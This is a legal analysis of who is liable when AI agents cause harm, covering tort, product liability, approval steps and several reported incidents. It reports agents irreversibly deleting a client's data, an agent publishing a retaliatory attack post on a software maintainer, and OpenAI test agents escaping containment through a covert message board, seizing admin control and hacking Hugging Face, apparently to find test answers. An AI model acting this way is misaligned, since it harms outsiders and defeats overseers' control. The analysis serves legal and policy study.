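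The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal system of product liability for AI. Under Title II, a developer's contract with a deployer could not waive any right, rule out any forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the bill covers. The same ban would apply to the terms and conditions that developers and deployers give to others. Courts would not enforce terms that broke these rules.

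Anthropic's commercial terms show what this could change. They send most disputes to arbitration and waive jury trials and class actions. A ban on ruling out forums and procedures appears to cover all three. Whether the cap would be allowed is less certain. A limit of $6,000 on a loss of $100,000 sounds unreasonable, but the developer could argue that it charged $6,000 because of the limit and would otherwise have charged the storage firm far more. Judges would have to work out what "unreasonably" means, probably over several years.

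Title II does not mention indemnities by name, so it's unclear whether a developer could still make deployers cover outsiders' claims. Under another part of the bill, an injured party could hold the deployer liable if the developer is insolvent or cannot be brought to court. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, including legal fees, though that right would be worth little if the developer is insolvent. Like S. 5051, the bill lapses in January 2027 if it has not become law.

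## Who pays when an agent damages someone else's data, systems or reputation?

The client whose files disappeared can recover its $100,000 from the developer only if a rule outside contract law makes the developer pay. Most of these rules are part of tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract.

Approval complicates all of these rules, so suppose for now that the storage firm had switched off the approval step before the agent deleted the four volumes. The client's simplest option is still to sue the firm for breach of contract. The client needs tort law if the contract caps the firm's liability at a small sum or if the firm cannot pay.

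### Proving that the firm was careless

To win in negligence, the client must prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Carelessness is the easiest of these to prove here. The firm let an agent delete clients' disks when the job mostly required finding out which ones cost money, kept no copies, and had turned off the check that came with the product. A 48-hour delay like Railway's would have cost almost nothing. The client can also point to the manager's vague instruction, since an employer is liable for its human staff's carelessness at work.

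Courts rarely require the exact accident to have been foreseeable, which weakens the firm's likely argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent mistaking a dormant archive for rubbish. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh, and one exploded and badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held their employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

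Yao discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted, are foreseeable as a class even when nobody can predict the particular one. Yao accepts that this helps show somebody owed a duty, but doubts that it helps divide the loss among several parties. Showing a duty may be enough for the client. After the PocketOS deletion, a company that lets agents delete disks will struggle to claim that it never considered the risk.

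The kind of loss is a bigger problem for the person suing, because negligence law in England and most American states protects people much more from injury and property damage than from purely financial loss. Whether deleted files count as damaged property is unsettled. American courts have mostly considered this question in insurance disputes, and they have disagreed. A federal court in Arizona treated the loss of data in a power cut as physical damage in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), but a federal appeals court decided in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data is not tangible property.

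English law also generally bars negligence claims for losses that follow from damage to somebody else's property. A judge could therefore accept that wiping a disk damages it and still reject the claim, because the disk belongs to the cloud company.

The client's contract with the firm can also limit a negligence claim, because American courts often refuse to let customers use negligence law to get more than the contract promised.

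### Proving that the developer was careless

A client who sues the developer must show that a careful company would have built or tested the agent differently. Such a company might have made the agent check whose files a volume contained, or made it impossible to switch off approval for deletions. Much of the evidence is in the developer's test results and in logs that the client has never seen.

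The developer will blame the firm, with some justification, because the firm granted the deletion rights, kept no backup and disabled the safeguard. A jury that partly agrees can reduce the developer's share of the damages under comparative fault. If the jury finds that the firm's conduct was a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing.

Purely financial loss is a bigger obstacle in this claim, because the developer had no dealings with the client. California allows some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant at an airport sued a builder whose delays had kept it from trading. The county had hired the builder, so the restaurant had no contract with him, but the state's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Here the client is in the restaurant's position, the firm in the county's and the developer in the builder's. However, the builder knew whose restaurant he was renovating,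 while an agent's developer may have thousands of customers and has never heard of their clients. In 2019 the same court refused to let businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove their customers away. A judge could easily decide that the claim against the developer is closer to the gas leak case and reject it.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defence for both developers and users of AI. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

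The storage firm therefore cannot argue in its defence that the agent's choice to delete the files broke the causal link to any human's actions. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The firm may argue that its precautions were reasonable or that the developer's design was to blame, and either defendant may argue that the client was partly at fault for keeping no copies of files worth $100,000.

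AB 316 bars the defence that the agent acted by itself, but it still allows the defence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A competent lawyer will recast the first argument as the second, and judges will have to decide how much of it to allow in that form. AB 316 also does not create any liability, so the client must still prove carelessness, a defective product or some other wrong.

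### Can an agent be a bad employee?

An employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work even if it hired and trained that person with great care. Extending this rule to AI agents would greatly help the client, who would have to show only that a human doing the same job would have been careless to delete a disk without looking at it, and that the agent was doing its assigned work. How carefully the firm had chosen and configured the agent would no longer matter. Bruce Schneier has proposed a similar approach, treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

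Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires somebody else to have committed a wrong, and software, which owes nobody a duty of care, cannot commit one. The Restatement views the agent as an instrument the firm uses. Dickinson Wright concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by claiming that its agent went on a "frolic". This is the old legal word for an employee abandoning the job for private purposes, and the employer does not pay for harm done on one.

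That conclusion is sound, but Dickinson Wright also writes that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", which goes too far for negligence. In contract law, treating an order as the user's own act usually settles who must pay for the goods, but in negligence it settles only who acted. If the head flies off a well-kept hammer and hits a passer-by, the carpenter has caused the injury but owes nothing unless they were careless. Under the instrument view, then, the client can identify a defendant but must still prove fault.

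### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao borrows from rules about people who work together, and first sorts human-AI interactions into three types. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, the person and the system divide the work. Usually the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, as with the flight booking, but the system can also recommend something that the person then carries out, as with the fake citations in *Mata*. In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its own goals or takes steps without checking with anyone. Yao's main example, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, though the user never asked for that.

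Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm, using four questions that the interaction log should answer:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally consequential, harmful to outsiders or beyond the user's ordinary environment?

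A harmful step that served the human's goal counts as collaboration even if nobody authorised it. If nothing in the log connects the step to that goal, or the agent was pursuing a new aim of its own, the step counts as drift. An agent that crosses a high-risk boundary should have asked first, but the crossing does not determine whether the step was collaboration or drift.

Deleting the volumes counts as collaboration because the agent had permission and deleting unused disks served the goal the manager had set. The agent also crossed a high-risk boundary, since the deletion was irreversible and harmed an outsider. The PocketOS case is classified the same way, because that agent also deleted the volume to get on with its task.

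For this kind of collaboration, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A homeowner tells a builder what to build, the builder decides how, and the homeowner generally does not pay if the builder's methods injure a neighbour. Yao would likewise place liability for an agent's harmful choice of means on the developer or deployer that left the agent so unconstrained. Yao applies the frolic rule to drift. The user's responsibility ends completely, and the developer faces strict liability for designing a system that could abandon its task.

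### Contractor or instrument?

The contractor comparison works well for a consumer using a finished product, as Sebastian Heyneman was in the Davos sponsorship case, but badly for the storage firm, because the firm is both the deployer and, through its manager, the user. Yao's rule would excuse the firm in one role and hold it liable in the other.

The law also has good reasons for excusing the homeowner that don't apply to a firm using an AI agent. A builder runs a separate business, usually with its own tools and insurance, and the neighbour can sue it. An AI agent works inside the firm's account with the firm's credentials, and the firm can change its instructions or stop it at any moment. Courts look at facts like these when they decide whether a worker is a contractor, and most of these facts make the agent resemble an employee. Even a homeowner who hires a genuine contractor may have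 to pay if the builder was obviously incompetent or the work was unusually dangerous.

If liability depends on controlling the means, users also have an awkward incentive to give vaguer instructions and watch the agent less closely, because doing so makes them look more like a homeowner hiring a contractor. Yao's exception for users who knowingly granted blanket authority limits this effect, but a user who never thought about the agent's authority would still benefit.

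The instrument view is better on this point because it stops the firm from treating its own software as an outsider. The contractor comparison is a better reason to examine the developer's design than to release the user from liability. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against decided cases and that it depends on logs the likely defendants control. If logs are missing, courts could infer that they would have counted against whoever should have kept them.

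### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain an open-source software project, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. By Shambaugh's account, which Yao relies on, the agent then wrote and published a personal "hit piece" about him. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and write a blog. The operator used minimal prompts and did not read the post beforehand.

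Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's original instruction was ordinary collaboration, because it set a lawful goal and let the agent choose the means. The incident moved towards drift when the agent responded to a rejected contribution by attacking a person, which nothing in the operator's instructions called for. Publishing the post raised the question of design again, because the software let an agent publish claims about a real person without anyone confirming them.

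The second stage is debatable. An agent told to get its bug fixes accepted might attack the person rejecting them as a crude form of pressure, which would make the post a means to the assigned goal. Yao's test would then give a different type. Both types mostly move liability towards the developer, but they change what Shambaugh would have to prove. Drift leads to strict liability, while a bad choice of means leads to an argument about whether the safeguards were reasonable and how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent.

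It is also unclear which company would pay. The agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw, which people install and configure themselves. The developer might be a group of volunteers, and the company that supplied the language model may have had no part in the decision to connect it to a blog. The operator is therefore the obvious defendant.

Claims for damage to reputation avoid the problem with purely financial loss, because defamation law exists to compensate this kind of harm. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact and was at least negligent about whether it was true. Letting an agent publish unread posts about named people looks negligent. But if a court considered the maintainer a public figure, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.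 An operator who never read the post did not know what it said, so the maintainer would have to prove recklessness. English law is harsher on publishers because a claimant who shows serious harm generally does not have to prove carelessness, though the publisher may have defences such as truth or honest opinion.

### When the vendor is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns another way a developer might be liable, as an agent of the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, although Workday was not the employer. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case. American discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday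 a traditional part of their job, deciding which applicants to reject. The judge said that the maker of a spreadsheet, by contrast, does not become an employer's agent just because the employer sorts applicants with it.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. It has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and in November 2026 Dickinson Wright still described the court as having let the theory proceed.

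The storage client could try the argument from *Mobley*, since the firm gave the developer's product a job that an employee used to do, but it would gain little. *Mobley* relied on statutes that explicitly mention agents, and negligence law has no equivalent. Calling the developer the firm's agent would not prove that the developer did anything wrong. *Mobley* matters more for AI agents that hire, lend or let flats, where the statute already forbids the result and the main dispute is about who can be sued.

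### Defective products in the United States

Under strict product liability, the client would not, in principle, have to prove carelessness. The client would still have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused a type of damage that the law covers.

Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in American law, because product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. That ruling was preliminary and the case concerned a teenager's death, so it offers limited help to a company that lost files.

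A defect can also be hard to prove, even under strict liability. Many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so the parties would still argue over much of what a careful developer would have done. The client would propose a delay before deletion or a compulsory approval step, and the developer would reply that it had supplied an approval step and the firm had switched it off. Product liability also usually covers injury and damage to other property, not purely financial loss, so the client again needs a court to treat its data as property.

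The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, could settle part of this question. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified or dangerously misused a system. Senator Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, argued at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI developers should face the same standards as other manufacturers, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

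### Defective products in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

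The client in the storage example has no claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the client is a business. The directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes and to data used for professional purposes.

Suppose instead that the fourth volume had held a retired couple's family photographs. The couple would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this much easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the couple may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

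The compensation might disappoint the couple. The directive covers material losses, and national law determines whether they can recover anything else, so they may receive little for the photographs' sentimental value. If they can restore the photographs from a backup free of charge, they have probably lost nothing the directive covers.

Its rule on other people's mistakes is more generous to the injured person. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the developer still owes the full amount and has to seek a contribution from the third party afterwards. So if the agent was already defective, the storage firm's decision to switch off approval would not reduce what the couple could recover from the developer, and presumably neither would a reviewer's mistaken approval. A court can reduce the payment only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was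 at fault.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have done more for businesses. It covered negligence claims and would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company whose data an agent destroys therefore depends on national negligence law, which varies widely between member states on purely financial loss.

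The United Kingdom still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, modelled on the EU's previous directive. The act covers property damage only if the property was for private use, and lawyers disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a product.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent can also do damage in a system that nobody gave it access to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, mainly those of an unreleased research model, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking activity. No human told the agents to attack another company.

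The fullest chronology comes from a lawsuit by the non-profit legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which drew on reports by OpenAI and the research organisation METR. As Bot Mutiny summarises the allegations, OpenAI meant to seal the agents off from the internet, apart from an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. The agents turned this tool into a secret message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, a group of about 700 agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers.

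Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to hacking benchmarks. It reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

Hugging Face is the natural plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST sued OpenAI instead on 29 September, though it knows of no agent that has hacked it. It is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access, but not for damages.

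LASST first has to show that it may sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can be enough. But OpenAI can argue that giving briefings on AI safety is part of LASST's normal work.

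### The problem of intent

LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously. But even without that defence, LASST must still prove knowledge, and OpenAI could respond that nobody at the company knew.

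LASST answers that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects, so missing a warning through carelessness isn't enough. LASST's strongest evidence is the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, just after the agents had taken over the tool meant to contain them. But someone could suspect that agents would misuse an internal tool without believing that they would break into another company.

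The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) raises the same difficulty. It is mainly a criminal statute, but people who suffer at least $5,000 in losses can also sue under it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could fall under the provision on recklessly causing damage. But that provision also requires that the defendant "intentionally accesses" the computer without authorisation. Their argument does not address this requirement, which recklessness cannot satisfy.

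The precedents they cite also don't cover a case like OpenAI's, where the company set its agents a hacking test and the agents picked the target. Robert Morris lost his appeal in 1991 over a program that copied itself across a network and disabled machines without further direction from him. He had not meant to cause that much damage, but he had designed the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars.

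Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases by what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to break in, the agent is just a tool and intent is easy to prove. If the user gives a capable agent a vague instruction, a court might ask whether the break-in was so predictable that the user knowingly took part in it. If an agent does something its operator could not reasonably have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove, unless the operator had ignored earlier incidents or disabled safety controls. OpenAI's case seems to lie between the last two, and the disabled classifiers count against OpenAI.

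Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trades between computer programs. It judged what a program's owner knew by looking at the programmer's state of mind. That made sense because the programs followed fixed rules, so a programmer who understood the rules knew how the programs would behave. The same reasoning doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI could have predicted it from the model's code.

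Intent is less of an issue when a computer's owner has told a company to stay out. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that logged into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission. A court ordered Perplexity to stop. Alston & Bird notes that the court focused on whether Amazon had expressly revoked permission, not on whether a human directed each visit. The order is on hold while an appeals court considers the case.

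### California's own lawsuit

California chose claims that mostly avoid the question of intent. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community, such as a factory's fumes. A court can weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

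The state also has more incidents to cite. According to IBTimes UK, it alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of these were successful attacks. In one, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it. If the allegations are true, they weaken any argument that the July incident was an unforeseeable accident.

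OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the claims. California wants an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would still have to bring its own case to recover its losses from the break-in.

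### A federal bill on hacking by agents

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the gap in the hacking laws. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders.

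The developer's part of the bill would make a real difference. "Had reason to know" is close to the standard for negligence, and OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know of a hacking ability it was testing, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. It is unusual to apply such a standard to a crime, and opponents will surely say that prison should require more than carelessness. The operator's part is less clear, because an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which at least identifies a human whose conduct a court can judge.

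The bill has not become law and faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The Hawley-Murphy bill would probably not help the storage client even if Congress passed it, because the agent deleted the files using access the firm had given it, not by hacking.

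## Does approving an action make the reviewer liable for it?

Suppose the storage firm had left the approval step on, as in the original example. The agent asked to "Remove unused volumes", and an employee clicked "approve" without opening the link. That employee will probably never pay the client anything, but the client can use the click to show that the firm was careless, and the developer can use it to argue that the firm should bear the whole loss.

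No general rule gives a reviewer's approval a legal effect of its own, so lawyers have to fit it into older categories. An approval can authorise the act, be evidence of what the reviewer knew, be a careless act in itself, amount to accepting a risk, or be a superseding cause that relieves the developer of liability. Each category has different requirements, so an approval that fits one may not fit another.

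### What a click can prove

A person *authorises* an act by agreeing to it, even without reading the details. As with a vague screen in the Davos case, approving without reading them may bind the firm to an outsider but still let it dispute responsibility with the developer. The employee agreed to remove unused volumes, so the firm can argue that nobody agreed to delete a client's archive. The developer will answer that the link listed all four volumes by name.

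Against the client, authorisation gets the firm nowhere, because the firm cannot consent to the destruction of somebody else's files.

An approval can also be evidence of knowledge, which some claims require, including the anti-hacking claim against OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee had approved a request reading "Log in to Hugging Face with these leaked credentials", the plaintiff would have most of the proof it now lacks. Approving a request of three vague words proves much less. Not opening the link could be wilful blindness if the reviewer avoided it out of suspicion, but not if they were just in a hurry.

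Criminal law raises the same issue. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses people whom an AI agent hires online to carry out one step of a crime, and concludes that their liability probably depends on what they knew. Krook would also make them strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Applied to reviewers, that proposal could punish people merely for approving an action too quickly.

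Approving the deletion without opening the link hurts the reviewer most as evidence of carelessness, because the client's complaint is that the reviewer didn't look. The client must show that a reasonable person in that job would have opened the link, and that opening it would have prevented the deletion. A careful employee would have learned nothing from a list of serial numbers, but this link showed the volumes by name, which helps the client.

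The employee still has a decent defense, because this request came after fifty-nine others that were mostly trivial. If most careful people would also have approved it, the employee was not careless, but the firm may have been careless to rely on the employee as its main safeguard. Evidence that reviewers often miss such errors could therefore help the employee and hurt the firm.

*Assumption of risk* is harder to establish, because the person harmed must have known of the particular danger and voluntarily accepted it. The client did neither, so the employee's click cannot count against the client. The defence could matter if the firm had lost its own files, but an employee who did not realise that the list included a live archive hardly accepted the risk of losing it. Yao would count turning approvals off against a user only if the user made an informed, specific choice, and the click would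 not meet that standard either. In many American states, the defence would only reduce the damages, as part of comparative fault.

### Employees, consumers and professionals

In the United States and England, an employee who carelessly injures someone at work is usually personally liable, and so is the employer. Claimants nearly always pursue the employer, which has the money and the insurance. If the loss is purely financial, the employee may not owe the client any duty.

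Can the employer then recover the money from the employee? The House of Lords allowed it in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California takes the opposite approach and generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. An employee who approves a disastrous deletion is much more likely to lose the job than to receive a bill. (If the firm pays an outside company to answer the agent's requests, that company may be liable itself.)

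A consumer who approves an agent's action has no employer to pay damages for them. Their approval may reduce what they can recover from the developer if the action harms them, and it can be the basis of a claim against them if the action harms someone else. For example, Scott Shambaugh would find it easier to prove recklessness if the operator of the agent that attacked him had read and approved its post.

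Licensed professionals are held to the strictest standard, that of a reasonably competent member of their profession. They can also lose their licence, regardless of who pays the damages. Yao compares a professional who follows an AI system's recommendation to a physician who relies on a radiologist's reading. The physician must use independent judgment, notice obviously wrong advice, and ask about anything ambiguous. How much a professional can check depends on what information the system provides. If it presents a guess as fact, without sources or any sign of uncertainty, Yao would shift liability back towards the developer for negligent misrepresentation.

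### Dividing the client's $100,000

Suppose the client overcomes the obstacles to suing both companies, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the firm and 40% on the developer. The firm's share includes the employee's carelessness, the missing backup and the overly broad deletion rights.

Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the client can collect the full amount from either company, and a company that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the other through a claim called *contribution*. In the last row of the table, the firm has also promised to indemnify the developer.

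| Rule | What the client can collect | Firm's final cost | Developer's final cost | Client's recovery if the firm has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 from the firm and $40,000 from the developer | $60,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | $100,000 in total, from either or both | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with an indemnity from the firm | $100,000 in total, from either or both | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

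The first two rules differ only when somebody cannot pay. If the firm is bankrupt, several liability leaves the client $60,000 short, while joint and several liability makes the developer pay the firm's share as well. The indemnity is then worthless to the developer. English law generally uses joint and several liability, as does California for economic losses like this one. Florida mostly uses several liability.

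The indemnity may also not cover the developer's own carelessness, because many American courts require clear wording for that. If the clause is vague, the companies could end up back at the 60/40 split.

Now suppose the deleted files belonged to the firm itself and were worth the same $100,000. The firm is now the injured party, and its own fault counts against it. Under *pure comparative fault*, which California and New York use, it recovers the developer's 40%, or $40,000. English law would produce much the same result. In Texas, and since 2023 in most negligence cases in Florida, a claimant whose share of the fault exceeds half recovers nothing, so the firm gets nothing. (A liability cap in the developer's contract could reduce the $40,000 as well.)

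In a state with such a bar, raising the firm's share of fault from 50% to 51% saves the developer $50,000. A recorded approval can therefore be very valuable to a developer even if it falls far short of a complete defence, because a small change in how the jury divides fault can be enough.

### Can the approval free the developer?

If the approval were a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing and no one would have to divide fault by percentage. In California, AB 316 stops the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, which gives it more reason to blame the person who approved the action.

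The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another influential summary of American law, makes this defence difficult. A later act does not free the original wrongdoer from liability if it falls within the risks that made the original conduct wrongful. Suppose the developer carelessly designed its agent to label as "unused" any disk that nobody had opened for months. That design is dangerous because somebody might believe the label, so the employee's mistake in believing it falls within the original risk.

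In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) apply this rule to agents that conceal part of what they do. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The product does not tell the user that these agents exist or ask for approval of their actions. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's failure to intervene cannot be a superseding cause, because it is a foreseeable result of the developer's decision to hide what was happening.

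They would treat the case differently if a user deliberately defeated sound safeguards. If someone tricks an agent into bypassing a competitor's access restrictions, the developer may well escape liability, unless the safeguards were so weak that the misuse was foreseeable.

The argument about hidden conduct is convincing for the case it describes, where the user had no chance to stop the agent, but the storage employee had a chance and clicked "approve". The software also disclosed the names of the volumes, although it put them behind a link and displayed the agent's own conclusion, "unused", up front. A court could reasonably blame the developer for that layout and the employee for not opening the link, which would be a reason to divide the loss.

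The *learned-intermediary rule* for prescription drugs gives developers a better reply. A drug company generally has to warn the patient about side effects, but in most American states it satisfies this duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor, unlike the manufacturer, knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Yao notes that some courts have applied the rule even when the company also marketed the drug to patients, citing a 2012 Texas Supreme Court decision.

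Similarly, an AI agent's developer knows how the agent behaves in general, but only the firm using it knows which disk contains a client's archive. If the developer gives a competent reviewer accurate information about a proposed deletion, it can argue that it has met its responsibility and that the reviewer must decide. Otherwise, the developer would be responsible for decisions about businesses it has never seen.

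That argument works well for a doctor or lawyer using a product designed for their profession, and Yao accepts it there if the system discloses its sources, limits and uncertainty. It is much weaker for the storage employee. The rule protects a drug company only if its warning was adequate, and "Remove unused volumes" contained no warning. A doctor also has years of training and an independent duty to the patient, while the employee was answering requests between other tasks. Because the rule concerns warnings, it does not generally excuse a defective design.

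In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin based the manufacturer's duty partly on the fact that nobody could reasonably be expected to examine the bottle before the consumer drank from it. Under English law, a developer could argue that an approval step provides that examination. But later courts have generally asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably rely on someone to carry out an examination that would reveal the defect, so a theoretical opportunity to look is not enough.

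No court appears to have decided whether approving a particular action by an AI agent shifts liability for it. The Mondaq article describes the broader question of who is responsible for an agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. It also predicts that vendors will try to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. A developer could then argue that a careless approval breached the contract. The closest comparison tested in court involves cars that steer themselves while a person watches the road.

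### A driver who looked away

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

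Tesla asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee's negligence was the sole legal cause of the crash. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45-mile-per-hour limit for that road. Nobody disputed that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

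Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She reasoned that an injury can have several legal causes, and that the plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers, including McGee, complacent. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads even though its own manual said the system was not intended for them. An earlier Tesla commercial described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

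In the three months he owned the car, McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut down because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and turned the system back on. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use. An agent's software can similarly record that a reviewer has approved 59 requests after spending one second on each. A developer that collects such data and does nothing will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the next careless approval.

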